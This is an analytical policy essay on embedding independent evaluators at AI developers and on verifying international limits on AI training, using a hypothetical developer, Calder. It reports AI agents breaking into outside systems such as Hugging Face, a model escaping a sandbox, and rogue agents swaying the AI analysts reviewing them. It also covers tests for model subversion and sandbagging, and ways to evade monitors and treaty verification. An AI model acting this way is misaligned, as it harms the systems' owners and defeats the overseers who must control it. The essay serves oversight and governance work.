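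The standard also suits checks on a company's own safety commitments better than checks on its international obligations. Risk analysts may never need to see purchase orders for chips or the bills for a data centre, but a monitor checking a limit on computation would. Its agreement should therefore also give it the same access as the people who run the computing clusters.

### What the first evaluators could examine

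The first evaluator to work inside a frontier developer was a METR staff member who spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. METR's *Updates* says the job was to stress-test some of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's internal AI agents. The evaluator could work on the live systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses in them.

The pilot examined whether the monitoring caught bad behaviour, but METR's public account does not mention any assessment of how Anthropic's staff responded to the alarms. The pilot was also a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Three weeks was enough to show that the method works, but not enough for an evaluator to judge Anthropic's compliance with its whole safety framework.

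The next visit followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits so they could clear up questions about the data. It also gave them a fuller set of transcripts when they asked for one.

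They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used to coordinate. Three people could not read all this, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. These other agents were often unreliable. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, describes their analysis as "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

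The investigators also could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI restricted them to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period in less depth.

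These limits made it much harder to answer the larger question of why the models did it. In July, METR had proposed that investigators of serious incidents should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without this access, the team could describe what the agents wrote and did, but it could not test whether the same model would do it again under slightly different conditions.

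Another visit to OpenAI in the same weeks covered a narrower subject in more depth. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the company's monitoring of its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Escorts accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, as a monitor with continuing access could have done.

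### The schemes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies now have longer-term arrangements. Anthropic's, announced in October 2026, has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and more freedom to publish. Those in the highest tier, which only METR has reached, also get access close to an employee's.

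METR's team of six has office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). METR is also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

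OpenAI's November scheme gives each of four organisations its own subject. The company promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", in the words of a post that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes. The best-documented agreement is with Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months to test four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work secretly against its developers:

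1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

METR is examining OpenAI's largest training run so far in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

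| Term | Anthropic's highest tier | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | Staff of Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, risks, incidents and safety practices | One or two agreed topics for each organisation |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's original commitment | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
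| Systems and records | Internal tools on a par with those of the company's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, code, data and monitoring records that suit the topic |
| Contact with staff | Employees may talk to METR as to a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; assessors may ask for others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and anything outside the agreed topic; in Apollo's case, also material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |

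Anthropic's scheme is better suited than OpenAI's to checking a developer's own safety commitments, because METR is allowed to examine Anthropic's safety practices, a subject that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers. OpenAI's assessors do get sensitive material on the topics they assess. Apollo Research, for example, can query checkpoints from the middle of training and see the rewards the model received.

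Anthropic's exclusions are mostly easy to defend, but excluding the model's architecture could matter under a treaty. A common way to estimate the computation in a training run is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the amount of training text, and then by six. A developer might well treat the number of parameters as part of the architecture, and the monitor would then have to estimate the computation from the hardware. If 20,000 chips ran for 30 days, each capable of a thousand trillion operations a second and averaging 40% of that, they performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This method reveals less about the model's design, but it requires complete records of the chips.

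### Critics of both schemes

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the November scheme falls well short of this. Von Arx objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read Slack, the staff messaging service.

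The rules on staff contact are the most serious problem. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden something is unlikely to tell Apollo under these rules.

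OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three see the scheme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He calls the promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

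OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and they can ask OpenAI to confirm in a statement what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Her description is fair for the tools, but it doesn't explain why someone with an "employee-like" role needs permission to talk to most of the employees.

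Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raises a different objection to Anthropic's scheme in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares METR to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Employee-level access also means having as much to read as an employee, and six people could spend most of their time just keeping up.

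Krell is probably right that METR cannot cover everything. The AI assistants at OpenAI were credulous, which suggests that METR also can't safely leave all the reading to AI. But a small team can check a few important promises thoroughly if it chooses them itself and says which ones it left out.

### GovAI's recommendations

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers start with assessments of the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and model alignment. Evaluators should combine evidence from systems, staff and documents, with access parity as the baseline. They should assess continuously and investigate further after serious incidents or major changes. If evaluators have too few people for continuous assessment, repeated visits of flexible length are an acceptable temporary substitute.

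No agreement can list in advance everything an evaluator will need, so Charnock and colleagues would require the developer to give a specific reason for refusing a request. This puts the burden of justifying a refusal on the company and discourages lazy refusals. A written reason can also be compared with what the company later says in public.

The duty is weaker than it looks if "intellectual property" counts as a specific reason, since nearly everything inside an AI developer is intellectual property. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI withhold material on that ground, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. A better rule would require the company to explain what harm it expects from this evaluator seeing this item, and to offer the closest safe substitute. For instance, if Calder will not let a monitor handle a checkpoint, it could run the monitor's own test on the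 checkpoint while the monitor watches. The monitor should also log each refusal and the question it left unanswered.

Companies have secrets to protect, and some fear that evaluators could take them to rivals. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than remote access, because the company does not have to send sensitive material or passwords over the internet. Other fields offer models for controlled access. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must give its inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer and cannot take copies away.

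Such controls can go too far. Security specialists prefer to give each person only the access their task requires, which works badly for someone whose task is to find problems nobody has thought of. An escort who sits in on every interview will also learn which employees complained. A sensible arrangement at Calder would strictly limit what the monitor's staff can take out of the building but let them read fairly freely inside it.

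### Checking one promise at Calder

Suppose Calder repairs its sandbox, retrains the model that escaped, and records that the new version passed its security tests at noon on a Friday. Calder's framework lets staff use the new version from then on. The monitor wants to know whether the tests were genuine and whether anyone used the new version before then.

The monitor first checks that the model Calder's staff now use is the one Calder tested. It does this by comparing the fingerprints of the two versions. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file, and it changes if the file does. If the fingerprints differ, Calder deployed a different model from the one it tested.

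The monitor next reads the contract with the outside attackers to learn how long they had and what Calder let them try. It reads their full report instead of Calder's summary, then interviews them without anyone from Calder present. For the sandbox test, it asks for the transcripts of every attempt, including those the test team stopped early, and asks the team why it stopped them.

The usage log shows the first staff request at two o'clock on Friday afternoon, which looks fine, but the permission settings show that three engineers received access on Wednesday. Records from the machines that run the model show 300 chip-hours of work before noon on Friday, of which the security tests account for only 180. The monitor interviews the engineers separately. One explains that they had been using the model to fix faults in Calder's training code, through a tool that does not write to the usage log.

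Unless Calder can show that these facts are wrong, it has broken its promise. An outside tester with only API access would have learned nothing about this, and a reviewer of Calder's documents would have seen a pass certificate and a clean usage log. Assessors limited to pre-approved staff might have noticed that 120 chip-hours were missing but been unable to reach the engineer who could explain why.

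Calder's lawyers could create another obstacle by questioning the engineers first. The lawyers' notes would probably be legally privileged, and an exclusion like Anthropic's would prevent the monitor from reading them. The monitor must therefore be free to question the engineers itself. If Calder refused, the monitor would have to mark the promise as undetermined and record the 120 chip-hours next to Calder's reason for refusing.

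## Inspecting a private company under an international agreement

Calder's monitor found 120 missing chip-hours in the records of machines it knew about. A rival government will need more than that to determine whether Calder respects the international cap on training runs, because Calder might have trained a model on machines nobody mentioned to the monitor, and its own government might have helped hide them.

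Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four questions:

1. Did the developer make its declared models in the way it reported?
2. Do those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the agreement's rules?
3. Does the declared work account for everything that the known data centres did?
4. Is anyone hiding other data centres, or enough scattered chips to do the same work?

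A monitor with good access inside Calder, like the evaluators now embedded at some AI companies, could do much to answer questions 1 to 3. Question 4 concerns places where the monitor is not stationed. Finding one hidden data centre would settle it, but even a hundred visits that found nothing would not prove that none exists.

The evidence must also convince people who trust neither Calder nor its government. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security as the central political problem for some agreements, because whatever a state reveals to prove its compliance may make it less secure. Even a simple power meter raises this problem. The rival government would not believe readings from a meter that Calder installed, and Calder would not want a meter that the rival built near its chips. Both sides would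 have to examine the meter before anyone plugged it in, and then make sure that nobody swapped it.

### Declarations and chip counts

Verification normally starts with a declaration, which inspectors compare with what they can measure. For example, each nuclear facility lists its material by type, quantity, form and location, and the International Atomic Energy Agency compares the list with data from its own inspections (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). The opening stock plus what arrived, minus what left, should equal the closing stock. Inspectors look into any gap that measurement error cannot explain.

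Krawec's counterpart for AI is a hardware inventory report, which a developer or data-centre operator would send in confidence to a central authority. If Calder declared 20,000 chips in January, then bought 5,000 and scrapped 1,000, inspectors should find 24,000 in December. The counting is easy, and Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now only because no authority exists that could demand such reports. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if governments let them in.

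A count covers only the buildings that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart would find the rest by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could compare the factories' sales with the buyers' declarations and ask where any missing chips went. Tracking is easier because so few companies make the equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control. This method could miss smuggled chips and the many chips that companies bought before tracking began.

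Future chips might report their own locations. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several modest sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, may be able to train one large model together over a network. An agreement that covered only giant data centres would miss these smaller sites.

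### Accounting for the chips' work

A chip count shows only how much computing Calder could do, so the company would also keep a register of every job its chips ran. The monitor would confirm as many entries as it could, then assess whether the unconfirmed chip hours were enough for a violation of the agreement.

Suppose the agreement caps a training run at 10²⁵ operations, and Calder has 20,000 chips that each perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. In a 30-day month the chips supply 14.4 million chip-hours, and a run at the cap would take about 7.1 million. If the monitor can confirm how Calder used 95% of the month's chip-hours, 720,000 are unconfirmed, and Calder would need nearly ten months of unconfirmed hours to reach the cap. If the monitor can confirm only half, Calder could reach the cap in one month.

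The most direct way to confirm an entry is to repeat part of the training it records. A developer saves checkpoints as it trains a model, so a monitor can start from one checkpoint, run the same code on the same data, and see whether it arrives at the next. A forged log would probably fail this test. But the monitor needs Calder's code and data, and Calder will not send those abroad. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using a data centre that both sides trust to keep secrets, which they admit is "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that a cheat might design code or data to pass the test, and they list detecting such fakes as an open research problem.

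Other methods reveal less. Power sensors could show whether a data centre's total activity fits the jobs in the register, and network taps could record what the chips send each other. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one secure add-on processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. The processor's enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

They also like the cruder idea of limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside the group but only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers to customers, but not the constant exchange of data that a large training run needs. The monitor would not have to read any code. Calder would probably resist, because it would lose the freedom to move chips between serving customers and training.

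### Evidence from people

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The other three are network taps, sensors, and security features inside chips. If states built each layer fully, each could provide separate evidence of compliance, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

The layers that depend on people need little new technology. A secret training run on thousands of chips takes many engineers, and any of them could reveal it. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A Calder engineer who exposed a run that the host state had ordered would need protection from that state, which might treat the disclosure as a crime.

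A cap on computation doesn't stop companies from finding better algorithms and data, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, so some proposed agreements would also ban certain kinds of research. People may be the best source of evidence about such research. The paper's suggestions for enforcing a ban include whistleblowers, automated code reviews, and sting operations. Enforcement is easier because testing a research idea takes computing power and few people can currently advance frontier AI.

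Automation could undermine this approach, because if AI agents do most of the work on a secret project, there will be fewer employees to report it. Scher and Thiergart propose training AI systems to refuse to break international agreements. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for systems like those of 2024, but that it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

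### What governments could use now

The table combines the assessments of Baker and colleagues with those of Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras on site | How many chips a declared data centre holds, and whether any leave | Usable now, with the host's consent | Covers declared sites only |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs new or added hardware | A stolen key allows false reports |
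| Repeating part of a training job | Whether a declared job happened as reported | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code or data designed to fool the test |
| Power and other sensors | Whether total activity fits the declared jobs | Needs research and manufacturing | Different jobs can look alike |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared jobs | Needs research; some versions could fit existing chips | The tap itself could leak secrets |
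| Security features inside chips | What each chip did, in detail | Basic versions are common, but not secure enough against a state | Depends on suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Breaches of any kind | Usable now | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| National intelligence | Breaches of any kind, without the host's consent | Usable now | Hard to prove to third parties |

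Experts seem to disagree about how soon states could verify an agreement. Scher and Thiergart conclude that, with enough political will, states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

The groups disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what governments would tolerate. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement may have to cover intelligence agencies and armed forces, which would never let a foreign inspector move around freely. Both positions are plausible. Two frightened governments could start a crude, intrusive scheme quickly, but one that protected everyone's secrets would take years to build.

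### How much assurance a treaty needs

A rival government also needs to know how far it can rely on a clean report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at AAL-3 would take still less for granted. At AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues describe as treaty-grade, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

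METR's current arrangement at Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-2. A team of six with employee-level access can catch many errors and some lies, but it could not assure the Chinese government that Anthropic had hidden nothing important from the team, and doing so is not METR's job.

Even AAL-4 might not be enough for a treaty, because it addresses deception by the company under audit, not by the host state. If the state secretly ran its own training site with a copy of Calder's model, Calder's records could all be genuine and the audit could still miss the site. Verifying the treaty would therefore require chip tracking and intelligence about the rest of the country as well as the auditors' report.

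Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. This would suit an international agreement well, because the rival could get another inspection without accusing anyone. For example, a finding that Calder had complied in March would lapse if Calder connected a new cluster of chips in April.

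### Chemical weapons inspectors in private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best working precedent for sending international inspectors into private companies. Many chemicals that can go into weapons also have ordinary uses, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects commercial plants as well as military sites. Before the pandemic it inspected about 240 industrial sites a year.

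Each member state first collects figures from its chemical companies and declares the plants that exceed certain quantities. For one group of chemicals that industry makes in bulk, the state must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes a year, and the organisation may inspect sites that produce more than 200 tonnes. It gives 120 hours' notice, and an inspection normally lasts no more than 24 hours.

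Officials from the host state escort the inspectors. The inspectors may interview the plant's staff, but a representative of the state sits in. If the inspectors want a sample, someone from the state or the plant takes it while they watch. These rules protect the company, but a worker with something to reveal is unlikely to say it in front of a government official.

Any member state can also demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, whether or not the site has been declared. For these inspections the treaty allows managed access, meaning rules that let inspectors resolve a suspicion without exposing unrelated secrets. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to testing for chemicals the treaty lists. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If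 the host withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspected breach.

The treaty has an annex on confidentiality. The organisation classifies the information it receives, and its employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. In the United States, a company can bring a claim against the federal government for some losses that an inspection causes, including the loss of trade secrets.

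American law also protects a company that does not want inspectors at all. Under the 1998 statute, the government must ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse without giving a reason. If the owner refuses, the government goes to a magistrate judge. For a routine inspection it needs an administrative warrant, which it supports by explaining how the organisation selected the plant. For a challenge inspection it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The host state has promised the foreign inspectors access and uses its own courts to provide it, so they never have to force their way in.

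A similar law could work for Calder. But probable cause may be hard to show if the rival's suspicions rest on intelligence it refuses to reveal to an American judge. An AI agreement should therefore rely mainly on routine inspections, which do not depend on an accusation. Experience with the chemical treaty supports this. By the end of 2025, no member state had requested a challenge inspection, although several had publicly accused others of serious violations.

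Managed access also transfers fairly well. Calder could run the monitor's software on its own training records in a sealed room, and the software would report only whether a run had stayed under the cap. Some AI chips can already block code that both sides haven't approved, while keeping each side's data hidden from the other. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state, so the inspectors would still have to guard the room.

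The timing is harder to copy. In a challenge inspection, up to 108 hours may pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. They can watch the exits during that time, which helps them spot drums of chemicals leaving by lorry. Calder, however, could delete a model or send it elsewhere over a network within hours. A well-organised company can also erase a file completely, which is hard to do with chemical residues. An AI monitor would therefore need to preserve evidence continuously, for example by keeping sealed copies of logs that Calder cannot alter.

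### What a pacing commitment could limit

A commitment to pace AI development is harder to inspect than a ban on a chemical because the parties must first decide what to count.

| What the agreement limits | What a monitor would check | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a training run | Chip counts, job registers, repeated training steps | Split one run into several, build on an older model, or find more efficient algorithms |
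| The share of research that AI does | Which models researchers can use, and logs of that use | Relabel the research, or move it to a contractor |
| Release dates | Public launches | Use the model inside the company without releasing it |

Computation is the easiest of these to measure, and most proposed treaties use it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes proposals to regulate models above thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20,000 times the lowest threshold. The right threshold keeps falling because better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with less computation. One of the proposals would have governments review the threshold every year. Other researchers suggest every couple of months, but rival states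 seem unlikely to manage that unless they let a technical body make the changes.

The share of research that AI does is closer to what worries people about recursive self-improvement, but it has no natural unit. If AI agents write all the code and a human chooses the experiments, nobody can say what percentage of the research the agents did. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes limits on things that auditors can see. A developer might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving 5% for improving its models. Because the results are published, auditors don't have to separate safety research from capabilities research, since a company has little reason to fund advances that its competitors will read about.

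A developer could still cheat by having a customer generate training data and sell it back, so the AI Futures Project would also ban purchases of AI-generated data. Under another of its options, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would then have to decide which activities count as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is doable "with some iteration". That is reasonable for a domestic regulator, but less so for a treaty in which every disputed case becomes a diplomatic argument.

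Anyone, including a rival government, can see when a model is released without sending inspectors, but release dates have little to do with self-improvement. Fist and Khan observe in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public. A limit on releases could lengthen that period without slowing research.

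Anthropic recently adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In his essay, Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that runaway self-improvement might take six more generations of models, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

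A monitor could check a 14-day wait by noting when training ended and then looking at permissions and usage logs for the next two weeks. But in the wording that Häggström quotes, the wait begins "after training", so it does not clearly cover a checkpoint that researchers use while training continues. It also applies only to models that advance the frontier and to research "aimed at" improving capabilities. An honest company could apply those terms sensibly, but an agreement between rival states would need to define each term so that an inspector could apply it without asking the company what it had intended.

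### Measuring the speed of self-improvement

Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, objects in The New Indian Express that Amodei's proposed international speed limit on self-improvement would need "a speedometer nobody has built". Some supporters of pacing admit the problem, including one quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* who has "no idea" how to measure the speed limit.

AI progress is hard to measure, partly because it has no fixed scale. A model might double its score on one test and barely improve on another, and a developer that wanted to look slow could train its models to do badly on the tests that counted. It is also hard to separate AI's contribution to progress from that of extra chips or good human ideas. In August 2026, Fist and Khan thought the effect of automation on the speed of progress was still unclear. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is better evidence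 because it drew on internal data, but its range was too wide to show whether Anthropic would have been complying with a treaty limit of 1.5 times the earlier speed.

An agreement does not have to measure speed, as Sinha's own example suggests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. An AI agreement could likewise limit chip-hours, require waiting periods and restrict the age of the models that do research. Capability tests would still be useful. The AI Futures Project proposes that governments use them to decide whether to tighten or loosen the limits on computing, and a rough measurement would be good enough for that. It also thinks auditors could detect deliberate underperformance by giving a model extra training on the relevant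 tasks.

Limits on inputs can fail even when everyone obeys them. The first SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers in 1972, but both superpowers kept adding warheads to their missiles. Better algorithms could similarly let developers build more capable AI without exceeding a cap on computation. Critics are therefore right that nobody can yet enforce a limit on how fast AI improves itself, but this is a weak argument against limiting what inspectors can count.

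### How long an agreement can hold

Detection helps only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes work later in the pause, it has more computing power than it had at the start, so it catches up faster.

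In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. At the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader, but after two years it would need only 5.74. As this catch-up time shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. Nearly 19 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, monitoring begins to cost more than the agreement is worth to them. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it would not be worth starting if monitoring cost twice as much.

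A follower with as many chips as the leader would initially need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these examples could support.

Gan offers the figures as illustrations, not as estimates of what real countries can do. They also leave out the security risk of letting inspectors in, which might make an agreement less attractive than it appears in the model. The mechanism is still persuasive. The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips, so an agreement that also froze the number of chips would largely stop it from shrinking, and inspectors can already count chips.

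## What a monitor may report, and to whom

Catching a secret training run early helps a rival government only if someone tells that government in time to respond. Calder's monitor has a smaller matter to report. Three engineers used a new model before it passed its security tests, through a tool that did not write to the usage log. Who should hear about this depends on what each possible recipient could do with the information.

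### Five possible recipients

Managers can usually fix a fault faster than anyone else. Calder's managers could connect the tool to the usage log the same afternoon, and a private finding would give them no reason to be defensive. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer make one senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the evaluators' findings and overseeing the response. But if managers ignore a private finding, nobody else knows about it.

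The board can overrule managers, so the monitor should tell it about problems that managers caused, dispute or have not addressed. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting serious or unresolved concerns to the board. They also recommend that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan, and then report its progress. Reporting to a board has weaknesses too, since directors like Calder's may have approved the shortcut or may be worried about the share price.

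A government can order a company to stop, penalise it, or warn others who are in danger. Charnock and colleagues reserve reports to government for particularly serious or unresolved concerns that other mechanisms have failed to address. Trying other mechanisms first works for a slow problem, such as a company that keeps postponing a repair, but it works badly when a model is already on another company's servers. The monitor's terms should therefore let it go straight to the authorities when waiting would add to the harm.

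An international body needs to know only what is relevant to the agreement. The engineers' 120 chip-hours are trivial compared with the roughly 7 million that a training run at the cap would take. However, a tool that bypasses the log could have hidden other work, so the member states' shared office has a legitimate interest in knowing that Calder's records were incomplete. The monitor could report this without naming the engineers or describing the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency follows a similar rule. Under its standard safeguards agreement, it may give specific information to its governing board and to staff who need it, but it may publish only summaries, and only if the states concerned agree.

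Publication reaches everyone, including customers and the staff of other developers, and nobody can undo it. Charnock and colleagues list four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, covering the scope of the work, the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. Including unaddressed recommendations gives managers a reason to act on a private finding before the quarter ends.

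### What the company may cut

A redaction right is a developer's agreed right to remove defined kinds of information from a monitor's report. Few developers would let outsiders see anything sensitive without this right, but if it is broad, a developer can remove embarrassing information by calling it confidential.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR, the nonprofit with a team inside Anthropic, did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. By early 2026 it had more freedom. None of the companies covered in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a right to approve the publication, but each could remove any non-public information about itself and could leave the project without anyone announcing it.

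The terms for embedded evaluators took longer to settle. Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations, and the terms it announced in October give METR much more freedom than evaluators in its lowest access tier have.

| Arrangement | Can the company stop publication? | What the company may remove |
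|---|---|---|
| METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude | Yes, under non-disclosure agreements | Everything |
| METR's report on several companies, early 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw before approving the use of its information | Any non-public information about itself |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes SecureBio | Yes | Whatever it will not approve |
| Anthropic's middle tier | No | Sensitive passages, though evaluators may challenge the cuts in public |
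| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | No | Information in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | They publish after OpenAI has made its cuts | Confidential information |

According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted by Infobae, METR's embedded team may also describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. SecureBio has a weaker position because its report needs Anthropic's approval, which Anthropic can withhold. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

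The effect of OpenAI's rule, as Boise State Public Radio describes it, depends on what "confidential" means. Like "intellectual property", the word could cover almost everything inside OpenAI, so the rule protects a critical finding only if the contract defines "confidential" narrowly. Assessors may request statements from OpenAI, which could add useful facts to a report, but OpenAI would choose the wording.

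A monitor should be free to say that a redaction was material, meaning that a reader who saw the missing passage might reach a different conclusion. Suppose Calder's monitor writes that the company tested every new model before staff used it, "except in the following cases", and Calder blacks out the list. The list might contain one minor model or all of them. If the monitor may say that the redaction is material, readers will know not to rely on the sentence, and Calder can still keep the list secret.

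The right to object to redactions also makes a monitor's approval of them more credible. After reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) judged that the company's redactions were justified on balance. Readers had some reason to believe this because METR had seen both the redacted and unredacted versions and could have objected.

### Who settles a dispute over a cut

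Under Anthropic's terms, METR can protest a cut but cannot restore the passage. Public criticism hurts a company that has promised openness, but it hurts most after the first questionable cut, and readers may have stopped paying attention by the tenth.

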